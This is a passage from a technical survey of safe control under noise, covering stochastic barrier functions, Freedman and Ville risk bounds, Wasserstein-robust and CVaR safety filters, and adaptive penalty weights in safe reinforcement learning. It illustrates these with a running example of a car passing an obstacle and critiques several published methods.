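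The formula is weak because it doesn't include the strength of the noise, so the bound has to hold both for a car in a light breeze and for one that can lose all its clearance in a single step. For example, a car might keep its 1 m clearance with 99% probability at each step and otherwise lose all of it. It keeps 99% of its clearance on average, so it meets the condition, but its actual chance of a violation within 50 steps is about 39.5%.

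Cosner and colleagues tested the bound on a double integrator, a point mass with momentum, required to stay inside a unit square. Their nominal controller pushed the mass hard toward the right-hand wall, and a random force acted on the mass at every 0.05 s time step. Across 500 simulated runs, a filter that enforced the condition on expected h allowed fewer and smaller violations than a filter that considered only the average next state. The theoretical bound, which they call "quite conservative", was far above the simulated risk.

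### Bounds that use the strength of the noise

Cosner and colleagues replaced Ville's inequality in their 2024 paper with Freedman's, which takes the variance into account. It needs two facts about the noise: h never falls more than b below its expected value in one step, and its standard deviation over one step is at most s. With L = q^K h(0)/b and V = K s²/b², the chance of a violation within K steps is at most

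(V/(L + V))^(L+V) × e^L.

This bound doesn't require h to have an upper limit, which matters for obstacles because the distance to an obstacle can be arbitrarily large. It also stays valid if the noise distribution changes, as long as b and s still hold.

In this example, the clearance starts at 1 m and follows h(k+1) = 0.99 h(k) + w(k) for 50 steps, where the gusts w(k) are cut off at four standard deviations. The actual risks in the table come from treating the gusts as Gaussian.

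| Standard deviation of a gust (m) | Ville-type bound, with a 1 m ceiling | Freedman-type bound | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 39.5% | 32% | 1.6% to 3.2% |
| 0.02 | 39.5% | 0.4% | below 0.00001% |

The Freedman-type bound is still loose, but it tightens as the noise decreases. Cosner and colleagues prove that it is tighter than the Ville-type bound when the variance accumulated over the horizon is small enough and the system starts far enough below the ceiling.

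They also compare their bound with a worst-case guarantee. If h can fall at most b below its expected value in one step, it can never drop below −b/(1 − q), even if every gust pushes the same way at full strength. For the running car, with q = 0.9 and gusts of at most 0.2 m per step, covering every possible sequence of gusts requires a margin of 2 m. Accepting a 1% risk over 50 steps reduces this to 0.41 m. In their simulations, with q = 0.99 and disturbances of at most 1, the worst-case guarantee is that h stays at or above −100. They sampled disturbances from three differently shaped distributions, under which the long-run spread of h is only about 3 to 4, and ran each 1,000 times for up to 400 steps. Their bound stayed above the simulated risk and was much less conservative than the worst case.

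Their last test is close to the running example. A simplified model of a two-legged robot walks past a round obstacle at three steps per second, with random disturbances to its position and velocity. Here h is the distance to the obstacle's edge, so the Ville-type bound doesn't apply. They compared 5,000 simulated trials with the new bound for different disturbance sizes and values of q, and found that the bound rose gradually as the disturbances grew.

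The bound on risk also depends on the choice of supermartingale. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura, 2025) still uses Ville's inequality but applies it to a curved function, e^(−ah), which is tiny far from the boundary and rises steeply near it. The filter lets the expected value of this function grow by at most β per step, so the risk over K steps is at most e^(−ah(0)) + Kβ. On a simulated pendulum that Cosner and colleagues had used in 2023, the older condition guaranteed a risk of at most 21.1% over 100 steps, compared with 0.16% for a quadratic function and 0.10% for the exponential one. Each figure belongs to a different filter, so part of the reduction comes from stricter control. The method assumes Gaussian noise with a known covariance.

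Fushimi and colleagues then steered a point robot, which moves much like the first-order car, past four round obstacles. It avoided them in all 200 simulated runs of 300 steps. They report a guaranteed risk of about 0.30%, but this seems to cover only one obstacle. With their settings, Kβ alone is 0.3% per obstacle, so the union bound over four obstacles gives 1.2%.

Sensor noise adds a second source of risk, because the estimated position can look safe when the true one isn't. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (2026) bounds each risk separately and adds the bounds. The chance that the estimate crosses a chosen threshold falls exponentially as the initial margin grows, but rises with longer horizons and less certain predictions.

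### When the average position is misleading

A filter needs the noise distribution to compute the expected value of h. A common shortcut is to evaluate h at the average next position instead. The two values differ when h is curved, and *Jensen's inequality* gives the direction of the error.

Suppose a robot walks along a path 1 m wide, and h = 0.25 − y², where y is its distance from the centre line in metres. This function is concave, meaning that it curves downward. If the robot is equally likely to end up 0.3 m to the left or to the right, its average position is on the centre line, where h is 0.25, but h is only 0.16 at the two places where it can end up. A filter that uses only the average position is therefore too lenient.

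Cosner and colleagues correct this by subtracting a constant from h at the average next position. For a concave h, the error is at most half the largest curvature of h times the total variance of the noise. They tested the correction in a detailed simulation of a four-legged robot that had to walk along a path 7 m long and 1 m wide. From 15 minutes of simulated walking, they estimated a total variance of 0.000548 m² per step, which is also the size of the correction for this h. With q = 0.99, this small correction accumulates, and without noise it would hold the robot about 6 cm from the edge.

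Three controllers were each tested in 50 trials. The one without a safety constraint strayed furthest from the path. The corrected filter had the fewest and smallest violations, followed by the ordinary filter. The corrected filter also accounted for the robot's average drift, which the ordinary one did not, so not all of the improvement is due to Jensen's inequality.

For a round obstacle, h is usually convex, meaning that it curves upward. The average of h is then at least as high as h at the average position, so the shortcut automatically satisfies the condition on expected h. But that condition can hold even when the car often hits the obstacle. A common choice for h is d² − r², where d is the distance to the obstacle's centre and r is its radius, because it is smooth and easy to compute. With r = 4 m and an average position 4.1 m from the centre, h at that position is 0.81. If gusts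 move the car half a metre toward or away from the obstacle with equal probability, h is either −3.04 or 5.16, which averages 1.06. The noise raises the average of h, even though the car now hits the obstacle half the time.

When h is plain distance, gusts directly toward or away from the obstacle don't change the average of h. Sideways gusts of 0.05 m raise it by only about 0.3 mm at 4 m from the centre. Curvature therefore hardly affects the car in the running example, but individual outcomes can still be bad when the average is fine.

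### Chance constraints, value-at-risk and CVaR

A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a violation directly:

P(h ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the accepted risk. It can apply to each step or to a whole drive, and the difference is large. Suppose a filter guarantees 99% safety at the next step, whatever the current state. If the car can fully correct its position in one step, an average next clearance of 2.33 × 0.05 ≈ 0.12 m is enough, because only one gust intervenes. When the errors at different steps are independent, though, a car that always uses the full 1% has a 39.5% risk of at least one violation over 50 steps.

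In *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints*, Zhao, Cai and Yin (2026) apply their chance constraint to the whole horizon and combine a barrier filter with a Kalman filter, which estimates a state from noisy measurements. They also show that the Jensen correction works without a concave h. In one test, the safe set was everything on one side of a straight line. None of 100 runs stayed safe without a safety constraint, compared with 5% under a barrier filter without a noise correction and 76% under the corrected filter. Because a linear h has no curvature, the correction acted only as a margin in this test. They had tuned it to match the 76% of an existing method, and stricter settings of both methods reached 99%.

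A chance constraint counts violations but ignores how bad they are. Grazing an obstacle by 1 cm counts the same as driving a metre into it. Risk measures from finance can make this distinction. The *value-at-risk* (VaR) at a level such as 20% is the clearance that separates the worst 20% of cases from the rest. The *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is the average clearance within that worst 20%. (Many papers define both in terms of losses, which reverses the signs.)

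Suppose ten test drives end with these smallest clearances, in metres:

−0.30, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.75.

- The mean is 0.30 m, which gives no hint of a problem.
- One drive in ten breaks the safety constraint, so the sample meets a chance constraint of 80% or 90% but not one of 95%.
- The worst 20% are the two drives at −0.30 m and 0.10 m. The VaR at 20% is therefore 0.10 m, which is still on the safe side.
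- The CVaR at 20% is the average of those two drives, −0.10 m, so a requirement that CVaR be at least zero fails.

If the worst drive had ended at −1.30 m, the VaR and the violation rate would be the same, but the CVaR would fall to −0.60 m. Requiring a CVaR of at least zero at level ε is at least as strict as the chance constraint with the same ε, because the average of the worst cases can't be higher than the best of them.

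Under Gaussian noise, the stricter CVaR constraint requires only slightly more margin. The car in the running example needs 0.31 m to keep its CVaR at the 1% level at or above zero at each step, compared with 0.27 m for the chance constraint. The gap widens when rare gusts are much stronger than they would be under a Gaussian distribution. CVaR can also be slow to compute. The method that Zhao and colleagues matched uses the worst CVaR over a range of possible distributions. It was slightly faster than their own filter with a straight boundary, but with an elliptical safe set it averaged about 3 to 5 seconds, compared with roughly 50 milliseconds for their filter.

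All of these margins depend on knowing the noise distribution. If the gusts are 20% stronger than the designer assumed, the 0.41 m margin is only 2.95 standard deviations, and the bound on the risk over 50 steps rises from 1% to 8%. Cosner and colleagues assume the distribution is known exactly and suggest extending their condition to a class of distributions. Chriat and Sun take this approach for the simulated car, using a barrier function based on CVaR and an ambiguity set of noise distributions.

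## The car experiment: learning the worst-case noise over episodes

The 0.41 m margin works for gusts of known strength. Chriat and Sun consider a designer who has samples of the noise but expects conditions on the road to differ from them. They require the barrier condition to hold on average under every noise distribution close to the sampled one. Their algorithm searches for the worst of these distributions over many training episodes.

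### The distance between two noise distributions

"Close" here means a small *Wasserstein distance*, which is the least effort it takes to turn one distribution into another. Suppose the designer has measured ten gusts and gives each a probability of one tenth. An adversary may change the gusts, and the cost of each change is its size times the gust's probability. Strengthening all ten gusts by 0.1 m/s costs 0.1 m/s. Strengthening one of them by 1 m/s and leaving the other nine alone also costs 0.1 m/s. In general,

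W(p, p₀) = min E‖ω − ω₀‖,

where ω follows the new distribution p, ω₀ follows the sampled distribution p₀, and the minimum runs over all ways of pairing the two. The *ambiguity set* contains every distribution within a chosen radius ρ of p₀. With ρ = 0.1 m/s, it includes both of the altered distributions above.

This is the type-1 distance, which averages the shifts. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) also defines versions that give large shifts more weight. The most extreme, the type-∞ distance, counts only the largest shift, so it is still 0.1 m/s for the ten small changes but 1 m/s for the single large one.

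Chriat and Sun prefer the Wasserstein distance to the Kullback-Leibler divergence because it is symmetric: the distance from p to p₀ equals the distance from p₀ to p. A more practical difference is that a Wasserstein set can account for gusts that nobody has measured. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains that a Kullback-Leibler set around p₀ contains only distributions that put probability where p₀ already does. If p₀ is built from ten measured gusts, the set contains only other weightings of those ten. If the strongest was 0.8 m/s, every distribution in the set gives a gust of 0.9 m/s zero probability. A Wasserstein set includes distributions with such a gust, as long as it is rare enough or close enough to a measured one.

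### The closest action that is safe under the worst distribution

With noise in the dynamics, the left-hand side of the barrier condition becomes

H(x, u, ω) = ∇h · (f(x) + g(x)u + ω) + αh(x),

where ∇h is the gradient of h. If h is plain distance, ∇h is the unit vector that points from the obstacle's centre to the car. The filter that Chriat and Sun want would solve

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖²  subject to  E[H(x, u, ω)] ≥ 0 for every distribution in the ambiguity set.

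This problem is *bi-level* because the computer must find the worst-case distribution for an action before it can check that action. The inner search is over probability distributions, which can have infinitely many free parameters. Chriat and Sun simplify it in two stages. They first search over noise vectors instead of distributions, letting an adversary move each sample ω₀ by at most a fixed distance. They then take this search out of the filter and spread it over the training episodes.

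The second stage is based on the idea that the noise vector that reduces the reward most should also be the hardest one for the safety constraint. Worse noise forces the filter to correct the policy's actions more strongly, and stronger corrections reduce the reward.

### One training episode

The algorithm keeps a single noise vector ω, which starts at a random value, alongside the actor and critic of DDPG. An episode then runs as follows:

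1. The actor proposes an action and the algorithm adds exploration noise to it.
2. The filter averages H over samples ω₀ of the noise and returns the closest action for which this average is not negative.
3. The car executes the filtered action. The algorithm stores the transition, including the proposed action, the filtered action and the noise sample, and updates the actor and critic.
4. After the last step, the algorithm computes the loss, which is the discounted sum of the rewards with its sign reversed.
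5. It computes how the loss changes with the filtered actions and how the filtered actions change with the noise. By the chain rule, the product is the gradient of the loss with respect to the noise.
6. It moves ω a small step along this gradient, toward a higher loss. If ω leaves a ball around the mean of the samples, the algorithm puts it back at the nearest point on the ball's surface. This is *projected gradient ascent*.

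The fifth step requires the derivative of the solution of an optimisation problem. A quadratic program has no general solution formula, but its solution satisfies a set of equations called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions. In these equations, the pull of the objective balances the push of the constraints, and a constraint pushes only if the solution lies exactly on it. Differentiating the equations gives a linear system for how fast the solution changes with an input. Software packages for *differentiable convex programming* do this automatically.

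For the first-order car, the derivative is simple enough to work out by hand. Write n for the unit vector ∇h, and ignore the turning rate and the speed limits. The filter returns

u_filtered = u + n × max(0, −αh − n·u − n·ω).

In the worked example from the first section, the car had 1 m of clearance, n was (−0.8, −0.6), and the filter changed the proposal (2, 0) to (1.52, −0.36). If the filter also assumes a push of 0.1 m/s toward the obstacle, ω = (0.08, 0.06), the required correction grows from 0.6 to 0.7 m/s and the filtered action becomes (1.44, −0.42). The car approaches at 0.9 m/s instead of 1 m/s, arrives later and loses some reward. Gradient ascent therefore turns ω further toward the obstacle and lengthens it until it reaches the surface of the ball.

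When the filter leaves the proposal unchanged, small changes in ω have no effect on the action, so the gradient is zero. The algorithm learns about the noise only from time steps when the filter intervenes.

### What the cars and the quadcopter did

In the first test, the first-order car drove past the obstacle with noise in its dynamics. Under the nominal policy, the car swerved along the obstacle's outline but still broke the safety constraint. The noise-adapted policy adjusted after several episodes and then steered the car around the obstacle with what Chriat and Sun call "a very safe margin".

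The second-order car behaved similarly. Under the nominal policy, it also narrowly missed the finish, which Chriat and Sun attributed to the noise.

The last test used a simplified quadcopter that had to land inside a cone. The constraint is z² − (x² + y²)/tan²δ ≥ 0, where z is the height and δ is the cone's half-angle. At a half-angle of 30°, the quadcopter may be 5.8 m off the axis at a height of 10 m, but only 0.58 m off at a height of 1 m. Chriat and Sun report that the noise-adapted policy outperformed the nominal one and kept a safe margin from the constraint over the whole flight. The printed equations set the quadcopter's velocity, not its acceleration, equal to the thrust terms. If the simulation did the same, the quadcopter had no momentum, and the second-order car was the only vehicle tested that did.

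This evidence consists of example trajectories, plus learning curves from three random seeds for each car. Chriat and Sun do not report violation rates, smallest clearances or the number of test runs. One trajectory that clears the obstacle could come from a policy with a violation rate of 0.1% or 30%.

Neither the text nor the captions give the strength of the noise, the radius of the ball, the size of the obstacle, or the constant α. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the noise was mild or severe. The trained car's clearance is also hard to interpret, because a large enough ball produces a wide margin under any noise.

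The learning curves don't show whether the car became safer either. Returns fluctuated from episode to episode but rose overall. Because the reward has no obstacle term, this rise shows only that the car got better at reaching its goal.

Chriat and Sun compared their method only with the nominal policy, under otherwise identical settings. The obvious alternative to compare it with is an ordinary barrier filter with a fixed buffer around the obstacle. The algebra of the barrier condition suggests that this filter and their method are closely related.

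### The barrier condition depends only on the mean

H is linear in ω, so its expected value depends only on the average noise. If the gusts average zero, the requirement E[H] ≥ 0 is the ordinary barrier condition and adds no margin, however strong the gusts are. In the running example, a filter that uses this requirement leaves the car inside the obstacle about half the time.

The algorithm's filter averages a limited number of samples, so their mean is rarely exactly zero. With gusts of 0.5 m/s and 25 samples, the average is typically off by 0.1 m/s. This error is equally likely to loosen or tighten the constraint.

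Chriat and Sun first write their condition as a minimum over the noise, and in the next step as a minimum over expected values. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no action meets the first condition. Taking the average makes the problem solvable, but it discards the spread of the gusts, which set the required margin in the previous section.

The ambiguity set restores a margin, because it allows the mean to move. The worst distribution shifts every gust by ρ straight toward the obstacle, which lowers E[H] by ρ‖∇h‖. For zero-mean gusts, the robust condition is therefore

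dh/dt ≥ −αh + ρ‖∇h‖,

where dh/dt is the rate that the model predicts without noise. This is an ordinary barrier condition with a margin of ρ‖∇h‖/α, in the units of h. If h is plain distance, ‖∇h‖ is 1. A radius of 0.1 m/s and α = 1 per second then give a margin of 0.1 m, exactly enough to cancel the steady crosswind of 0.1 m/s that took the car 10 cm into the obstacle. For this car, the robustness term of Kolathaya and Ames with ε = 10 gives the same filter.

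Random gusts still break the constraint. The clearance in the running example varies with a standard deviation of 0.115 m, so with a margin of 0.1 m, about 19% of time steps violate the constraint. If the gusts double in strength but still average zero, the margin stays at 0.1 m and violations rise to 33% of time steps.

A designer could choose ρ = 0.41 m/s to get the 0.41 m margin that keeps the risk over 50 steps below 1%, but finding that radius requires first working out the margin from the strength and persistence of the gusts. The ambiguity set is then only a way to enter a margin the designer already knows. *Addressing Behavior Model Inaccuracies for Safe Motion Control in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2024) notes that designers commonly set the radius large enough for the greatest plausible shift, which leaves the controller fewer permissible actions. It instead proposes a radius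 that depends on the accuracy of the behaviour model. Chriat and Sun suggest estimating their radius by Monte Carlo simulation but don't report the value.

A fixed radius can also interfere with the task. On the axis of the quadcopter's landing cone, the robust condition limits the rate of descent to αz/2 − ρ. This limit reaches zero at a height of 2ρ/α, so with ρ = 0.1 m/s and α = 1, the filter would stop the quadcopter 20 cm above the tip of the cone, and it could not land there.

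It is also unclear what the episodes contribute, because for additive noise and a known h, the worst shift has the closed form −ρ∇h/‖∇h‖, which a filter can compute at every step from the first episode onward. Learning would be useful if the noise entered the dynamics in a more complicated way, for example through tyre forces, but none of the tests includes such noise.

### Whether the fixed-radius step is exact

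Chriat and Sun call their replacement of distributions by noise vectors an equivalent dual reformulation. The standard result, *Kantorovich duality*, looks different. It states that the lowest expected value of H over the ambiguity set equals

max over λ ≥ 0 of { E[ min over ω of (H(x, u, ω) + λ‖ω − ω₀‖) ] − λρ }.

Here the adversary may move each sample any distance but incurs a penalty λ per unit of distance, and the maximisation finds the λ at which the total distance moved equals the limit ρ. The samples share this limit, whereas the fixed-radius version gives each sample its own. Bai and colleagues show that separate limits correspond to the type-∞ distance. For every other type, the adversary with a shared limit is strictly stronger.

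For a linear H, the two versions give the same answer. If the penalty λ is below ‖∇h‖, the minimization pushes a sample infinitely far, and if λ is higher, it leaves the sample in place. The maximum is therefore at λ = ‖∇h‖, and the worst value is the nominal one minus ρ‖∇h‖, just as if every sample had moved by ρ. The step is therefore harmless in this experiment, although the two versions aren't equivalent in general.

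The ten test drives from the previous section show how it can fail. One broke the constraint, and the two closest safe drives had 0.10 m and 0.20 m to spare. If an adversary can reduce each clearance by 0.05 m, still only one drive in ten breaks the constraint. If it can instead divide a total of 0.5 m among the drives, an average of 0.05 m each, it can use just over 0.3 m to push the two closest safe drives over the limit, and three in ten break the constraint. The difference matters when a designer limits the violation rate rather than the mean, as with the chance constraint that Chriat and Sun mention as a possible extension of their framework.

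For functions that are neither linear nor counts of violations, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) proves that the worst case is at most the nominal value plus a term that grows with the radius and the function's steepest slope. It also gives a lower bound by letting the adversary move the data points themselves under one shared budget. Bai and colleagues add that, for small radii and types above 1, the worst case exceeds the nominal value by approximately the radius times an average of the gradient's size.

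Chriat and Sun require the squared distance a sample moves to stay below a limit ρ_d, which corresponds to a radius of √ρ_d, but their projection step mistakenly uses ρ_d itself as the radius. With ρ_d = 0.01, the definition allows a shift of 0.1 m/s and the projection only 0.01 m/s, which would cut the car's margin from 10 cm to 1 cm. When ρ_d is above 1, the projection allows a larger shift than the definition does.

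The ambiguity set for the learned vector ω has another problem, because it bounds the average squared distance from ω to all the samples. This average equals the squared distance from ω to the samples' mean plus their variance. With gusts of 0.5 m/s along one axis, the variance alone is 0.25 m²/s², so no ω satisfies a limit of 0.01. The projection avoids this by measuring distance only from the mean, so the printed algorithm still runs, but its radius is no longer clearly connected to the original ambiguity set.

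### What the learned noise represents and where it goes

In the formal problem, the worst noise depends on the car's position, but the algorithm learns one noise vector for all positions. This simplification weakens the noise only slightly when the car always passes a single round obstacle on the same side. Along the arc where the shortest path touches the obstacle, the direction to the obstacle's centre turns by 47°, so a constant push in the direction of the centre from the arc's midpoint keeps at least 92% of its effect.

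If the policy later switches to the other side of the obstacle, however, the same vector points away from the obstacle, and a filter that assumes this push lets the car come closer than an ordinary filter would. With a vector of 0.1 m/s and no actual wind, it would let the car settle up to 10 cm inside. The same problem arises in a gap between two obstacles, because any push toward one is away from the other.

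*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes other robust methods in which the adversary may choose a different distribution for every combination of state and action. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) takes this approach and finds the worst case at each time step by optimising the single multiplier λ. It applies this to the policy's value, not to a separate safety constraint, so it would not by itself keep a car from hitting an obstacle.

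The learned vector also maximises lost reward, which is not necessarily the same as maximising danger. A headwind of 0.1 m/s adds more than half a second to a 10.8-second trip along the taut-string path at 2 m/s, but it hardly pushes the car toward the obstacle as the car passes. With a crosswind of the same strength, the filter adds 10 cm of clearance, which lengthens the trip by only 0.04 seconds. An adversary that considered every effect of the noise on the reward would therefore choose the headwind.

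Chriat and Sun's gradient happens to avoid this mistake because it omits the noise's direct effect on the car's motion and includes only its effect on the filter's corrections. A headwind therefore counts only where it changes a correction. But when a course has several obstacles, the gradient still favours the one where a correction wastes the most time, which may not be the one where the car is most at risk.

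It is also unclear how the learned noise reaches the filter. In the printed algorithm, the filter uses only the samples ω₀. The algorithm updates the vector ω at the end of each episode and returns it after training, but no line feeds it into the next episode. If the algorithm is run as printed, nothing in the training teaches the car to keep a margin, because the filter averages over noise with no consistent direction and the reward ignores the obstacle.

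The trained car did keep clear in the published trajectories, and Chriat and Sun attribute the quadcopter's result to the learned ω. Their code therefore probably uses ω in the filter, either in place of the samples or to shift their mean. If so, the margin comes from the closed form above, and most of what the car learned is a constant in its safety filter.

The algorithm draws a noise sample at the start of an episode and passes it to the filter. It is also unclear from the description whether the same sample then moves the car. If it does, the filter has the gust's value in advance and can cancel it exactly, which no controller on a road could do.

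### A barrier function for the worst few per cent

Unlike a requirement on the mean, a requirement on the tail of the distribution can account for the spread of the gusts. In their companion paper, Chriat and Sun build a barrier function from CVaR, the average over the worst cases. The noise there is in the constraint, so the car must satisfy h(x) + w ≥ 0, where w is a random error.

The full problem nests three optimisations: one defines CVaR, one finds the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball, and one finds the dual variable λ. Chriat and Sun fix λ in advance, which removes the third, and use duality to reduce the other two to a small convex program. They then differentiate the resulting CVaR with respect to the car's position and apply the barrier condition to that CVaR. Earlier work applied CVaR to the barrier condition instead, which Chriat and Sun consider a weaker criterion because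 it doesn't directly keep the CVaR of the original constraint within the safe range.

When the error is added to h, much of this method is unnecessary. The CVaR of h(x) + w is h(x) plus the CVaR of w, so its gradient is ∇h and can be computed without differentiating through an optimisation problem. If the barrier condition is also linear, applying the two operations in either order gives the same result, an ordinary filter with a constant margin whose size now increases with the spread of the error.

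One drawback of fixing λ is that the simplified formula omits the term λρ, which appears in the paper's general formula. This is the only term that contains the radius ρ of the ambiguity set, so the size of the set no longer affects the margin. The value λ = 1 used in the simulations is still sensible, because *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) shows that, for a piecewise linear loss and unbounded noise, the optimal λ equals the steepest slope, which is 1 here.

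The missing term is large. When CVaR covers the worst 5% of cases, an adversary can apply all of its allowed shift to those cases and move them by ρ/0.05, or 20 times the ball's radius ρ. If the error is unbounded, a radius of 0.1 m therefore requires an extra 2 m of clearance.

The simulations use the simpler of two approximations, which takes the worst sampled error as the estimated CVaR, so the 95% confidence level and λ have no effect. How cautious this estimate is depends on the number of samples, which Chriat and Sun do not state. Under Gaussian noise, the true CVaR of the worst 5% is 2.06 standard deviations. The worst of 100 samples averages 2.5 standard deviations, which is more cautious, but the worst of 10 averages only 1.5.

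The filter was tested on the first-order car and on a two-dimensional quadcopter, without reinforcement learning. The car steered toward its goal past a round obstacle with a noisy band at its edge. With an ordinary filter, it avoided the obstacle but followed a jittery path inside the band, while the CVaR filter kept it outside. The quadcopter followed a circular path with four obstacles on it, and the CVaR filter made it turn away earlier and keep a greater distance. Because the quadcopter has momentum, the filter needed an approximation that applies CVaR after the first of the two barrier steps. The evidence is again example trajectories, with no count of violations.

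Neither test has noise in the dynamics, where each gust changes the position from which the next one acts. With such noise, the order of the operations matters a great deal. In the running example, the worst 5% of gusts push the car toward the obstacle at an average of 2.06 × 0.5 = 1.03 m/s. A filter that requires the barrier condition to hold on average over those gusts at every step ends up with a margin of 1.03 m, as if the car always faced such a gust. Because the gusts partly cancel, limiting the CVaR of the clearance itself requires a margin of only 2.06 × 0.115 ≈ 0.24 m.

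| What the filter limits in the running example | Margin (m) | Time steps in violation |
|---|---|---|
| The mean, with zero-mean gusts | 0 | 50% |
| The worst mean, with ρ = 0.1 m/s | 0.10 | 19% |
| CVaR of the clearance (worst 5%) | 0.24 | 2% |
| CVaR of the barrier condition (worst 5%) | 1.03 | practically none |

The third row is the most economical of the four for a moderate risk, but it requires more information. A filter can evaluate the barrier condition from the current state and the distribution of one gust, but the spread of the clearance depends on how gusts accumulate over many steps.

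### The filter as part of the policy or of the environment

A safety filter can be part of the environment or part of the policy during training. If it is part of the environment, the actor learns from the rewards that follow its proposals and treats the filter's effect as part of the car's dynamics. If it is part of the policy, training differentiates through the filter, which gives the actor explicit information about how its proposal changes the executed action. Chriat and Sun take the second approach, passing gradients through the filter to both the policy and the noise. Both approaches are subject to what Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) call *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*: many unsafe proposals lead to the same safe action. In the worked example, the filter turns both (2, 0) and the more dangerous (2.8, 0.6) into (1.52, −0.36), so they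 earn the same reward. When the filter is part of the policy, the gradient along n, the direction away from the obstacle, is exactly zero while the filter intervenes. When it is part of the environment, a perfect critic would also have zero slope in that direction, but a real critic's errors can leave enough slope to learn from.

While the filter intervenes in the car experiment, the actor receives no signal along n, and the noise vector receives a signal only along n. The filter and its assumed noise therefore determine the clearance at those moments, and the actor mainly learns how to move around the obstacle.

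Markgraf and colleagues compared treating the filter as part of the environment with putting it inside the policy. They tested both options on a pendulum, a quadrotor, an energy management system and a point that has to find a short path around obstacles. With TD3, a successor of DDPG, treating the filter as part of the environment did clearly better on all but the pendulum, where putting it inside the policy did slightly better. Several runs with the filter inside the policy failed to converge. For A2C, an algorithm with a stochastic policy and a critic that values only states, they prove that the two options produce identical updates.

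Penalising the distance between the proposed and filtered actions removed most of the difficulty. With a suitable penalty, the filter-in-policy version of TD3 matched or beat the penalised alternative on every task, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. On the navigation task, which is the closest to the simulated car, the best actions lie at the edge of the safe set. The simplest penalty, which only pulls the proposed action back to that edge, worked best there.

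## Training with penalties and with varied or worst-case dynamics

A safety filter holds the car to a limit that the designer chose in advance. A policy can also learn to keep its distance, as long as violations cost something during training. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty from the return:

return − λ × violations,

where λ is the *penalty weight*. Some runs in each batch of episodes then score badly because the car touched the obstacle, and the updates shift the policy away from the actions that led there. As violations become rarer, this push weakens until it only balances the time that a wider path costs.

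Take the first-order car without its filter, and measure the return in seconds of travel time. Driving straight through the obstacle takes 10 seconds at 2 m/s. The shortest path round it takes 10.8 seconds, and each metre of clearance adds about half a second. Suppose a drive that touches the obstacle loses λ seconds, and the car spends 50 steps near the edge in the random gusts of the earlier section. The best policy then depends on λ as follows, with the union bound as the estimate of risk on the detour:

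| Penalty weight λ (s) | Best path | Margin (m) | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Straight through | none | 100% |
| 1.05 | Round the obstacle | 0.39 | 1.5% |
| 2 | Round the obstacle | 0.42 | 0.7% |
| 10 | Round the obstacle | 0.46 | 0.1% |

Between the first two rows the violation rate drops from 100% to 1.5%, so no fixed weight produces a rate of 5% or 10%. Peng, Mu and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System*, found a similar jump with a simulated car that had to follow another as closely as possible without letting the gap shrink to 2 m. The car kept the gap above 2 m throughout 0.18% of runs with a penalty weight of 10, and throughout all runs with a weight of 20. They wanted 90% of runs to be safe but found no suitable weight, because reducing the weight slightly made the share of safe runs collapse.

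### A weight that adjusts itself

The usual remedy is to let the algorithm change λ during training. After each batch of episodes, it compares the violation rate with the permitted limit and updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η(violation rate − limit)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the limit is 5%, η is 2 and λ starts at zero. A violation rate of 30% raises λ to 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. If the next batch has a rate of 15%, λ rises by 0.2 to 0.7, and at 5% it stays at 0.7. In optimisation, a weight of this kind is a *Lagrange multiplier*.

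The rule can't create a margin against noise that is absent from training. In a simulator without gusts, every weight above 0.8 seconds leads to the same path, which grazes the obstacle. Because that path has a violation rate of zero, raising the weight from 1 to 1,000 would add no clearance, and the update would keep lowering λ anyway.

Even with realistic noise, the penalty weight λ tends to oscillate. In the worked example, the violation rate reaches its limit while λ is still 0.7. Violations have just fallen by ten percentage points under that weight, so the policy keeps becoming more cautious. Because the violation rate can't go below zero, λ falls by at most 0.1 per update and needs seven batches without a violation to return to zero. If the policy drifts back toward the obstacle in the meantime, violations reappear and the cycle repeats. The correction comes late because λ accumulates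 past violations and the policy accumulates the effects of past values of λ.

In *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021) treat choosing the penalty weight as a feedback control problem, with the weight as the control input and the probability of a safe run as the output. The multiplier rule is an integral controller, which responds to the sum of past errors. A penalty proportional to the current violation is a proportional controller. It responds immediately, but it falls to zero when the violation does, so the policy settles with some violation remaining. Increasing the proportionality factor reduces the remaining violation but can cause rapid oscillations.

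Adding the two terms combines their strengths. In the worked example, a proportional term with a factor of 4 adds 1.0, 0.4 and 0 to the running sum, so λ becomes 1.5, 1.1 and 0.7. λ is highest when the policy is least safe and falls as violations fall, which damps the swing. A *derivative* term responds to the trend. If the violation rate climbs from 1% to 3%, the other two terms lower λ because the rate is still under the 5% limit, but the derivative term raises λ before the rate reaches that limit.

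Strict limits make the overshoot much worse. Suppose the goal is 99.9% safe runs and an untrained policy manages 30%. One update then adds 0.699 to the running sum. Even a perfectly safe policy can remove only 0.001 per update, so it would need 699 updates to undo that increase. Peng and Duan's team therefore stop the sum from growing while the shortfall is large and slow its growth while the shortfall is moderate. Control engineers call this *integral separation*. The team tested the method in a car-following simulation and on a real mobile robot, which avoided an obstacle that moved unpredictably.

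### Limiting a probability instead of an expected count

These two methods enforce a chance constraint over a whole stretch of driving. Earlier learning algorithms often used the union bound instead. To keep the chance of any violation below 10%, they kept the expected number of unsafe steps below 0.1. That is too strict when violations cluster. If a run with a violation typically contains ten unsafe steps, the limit allows violations in only 1% of runs.

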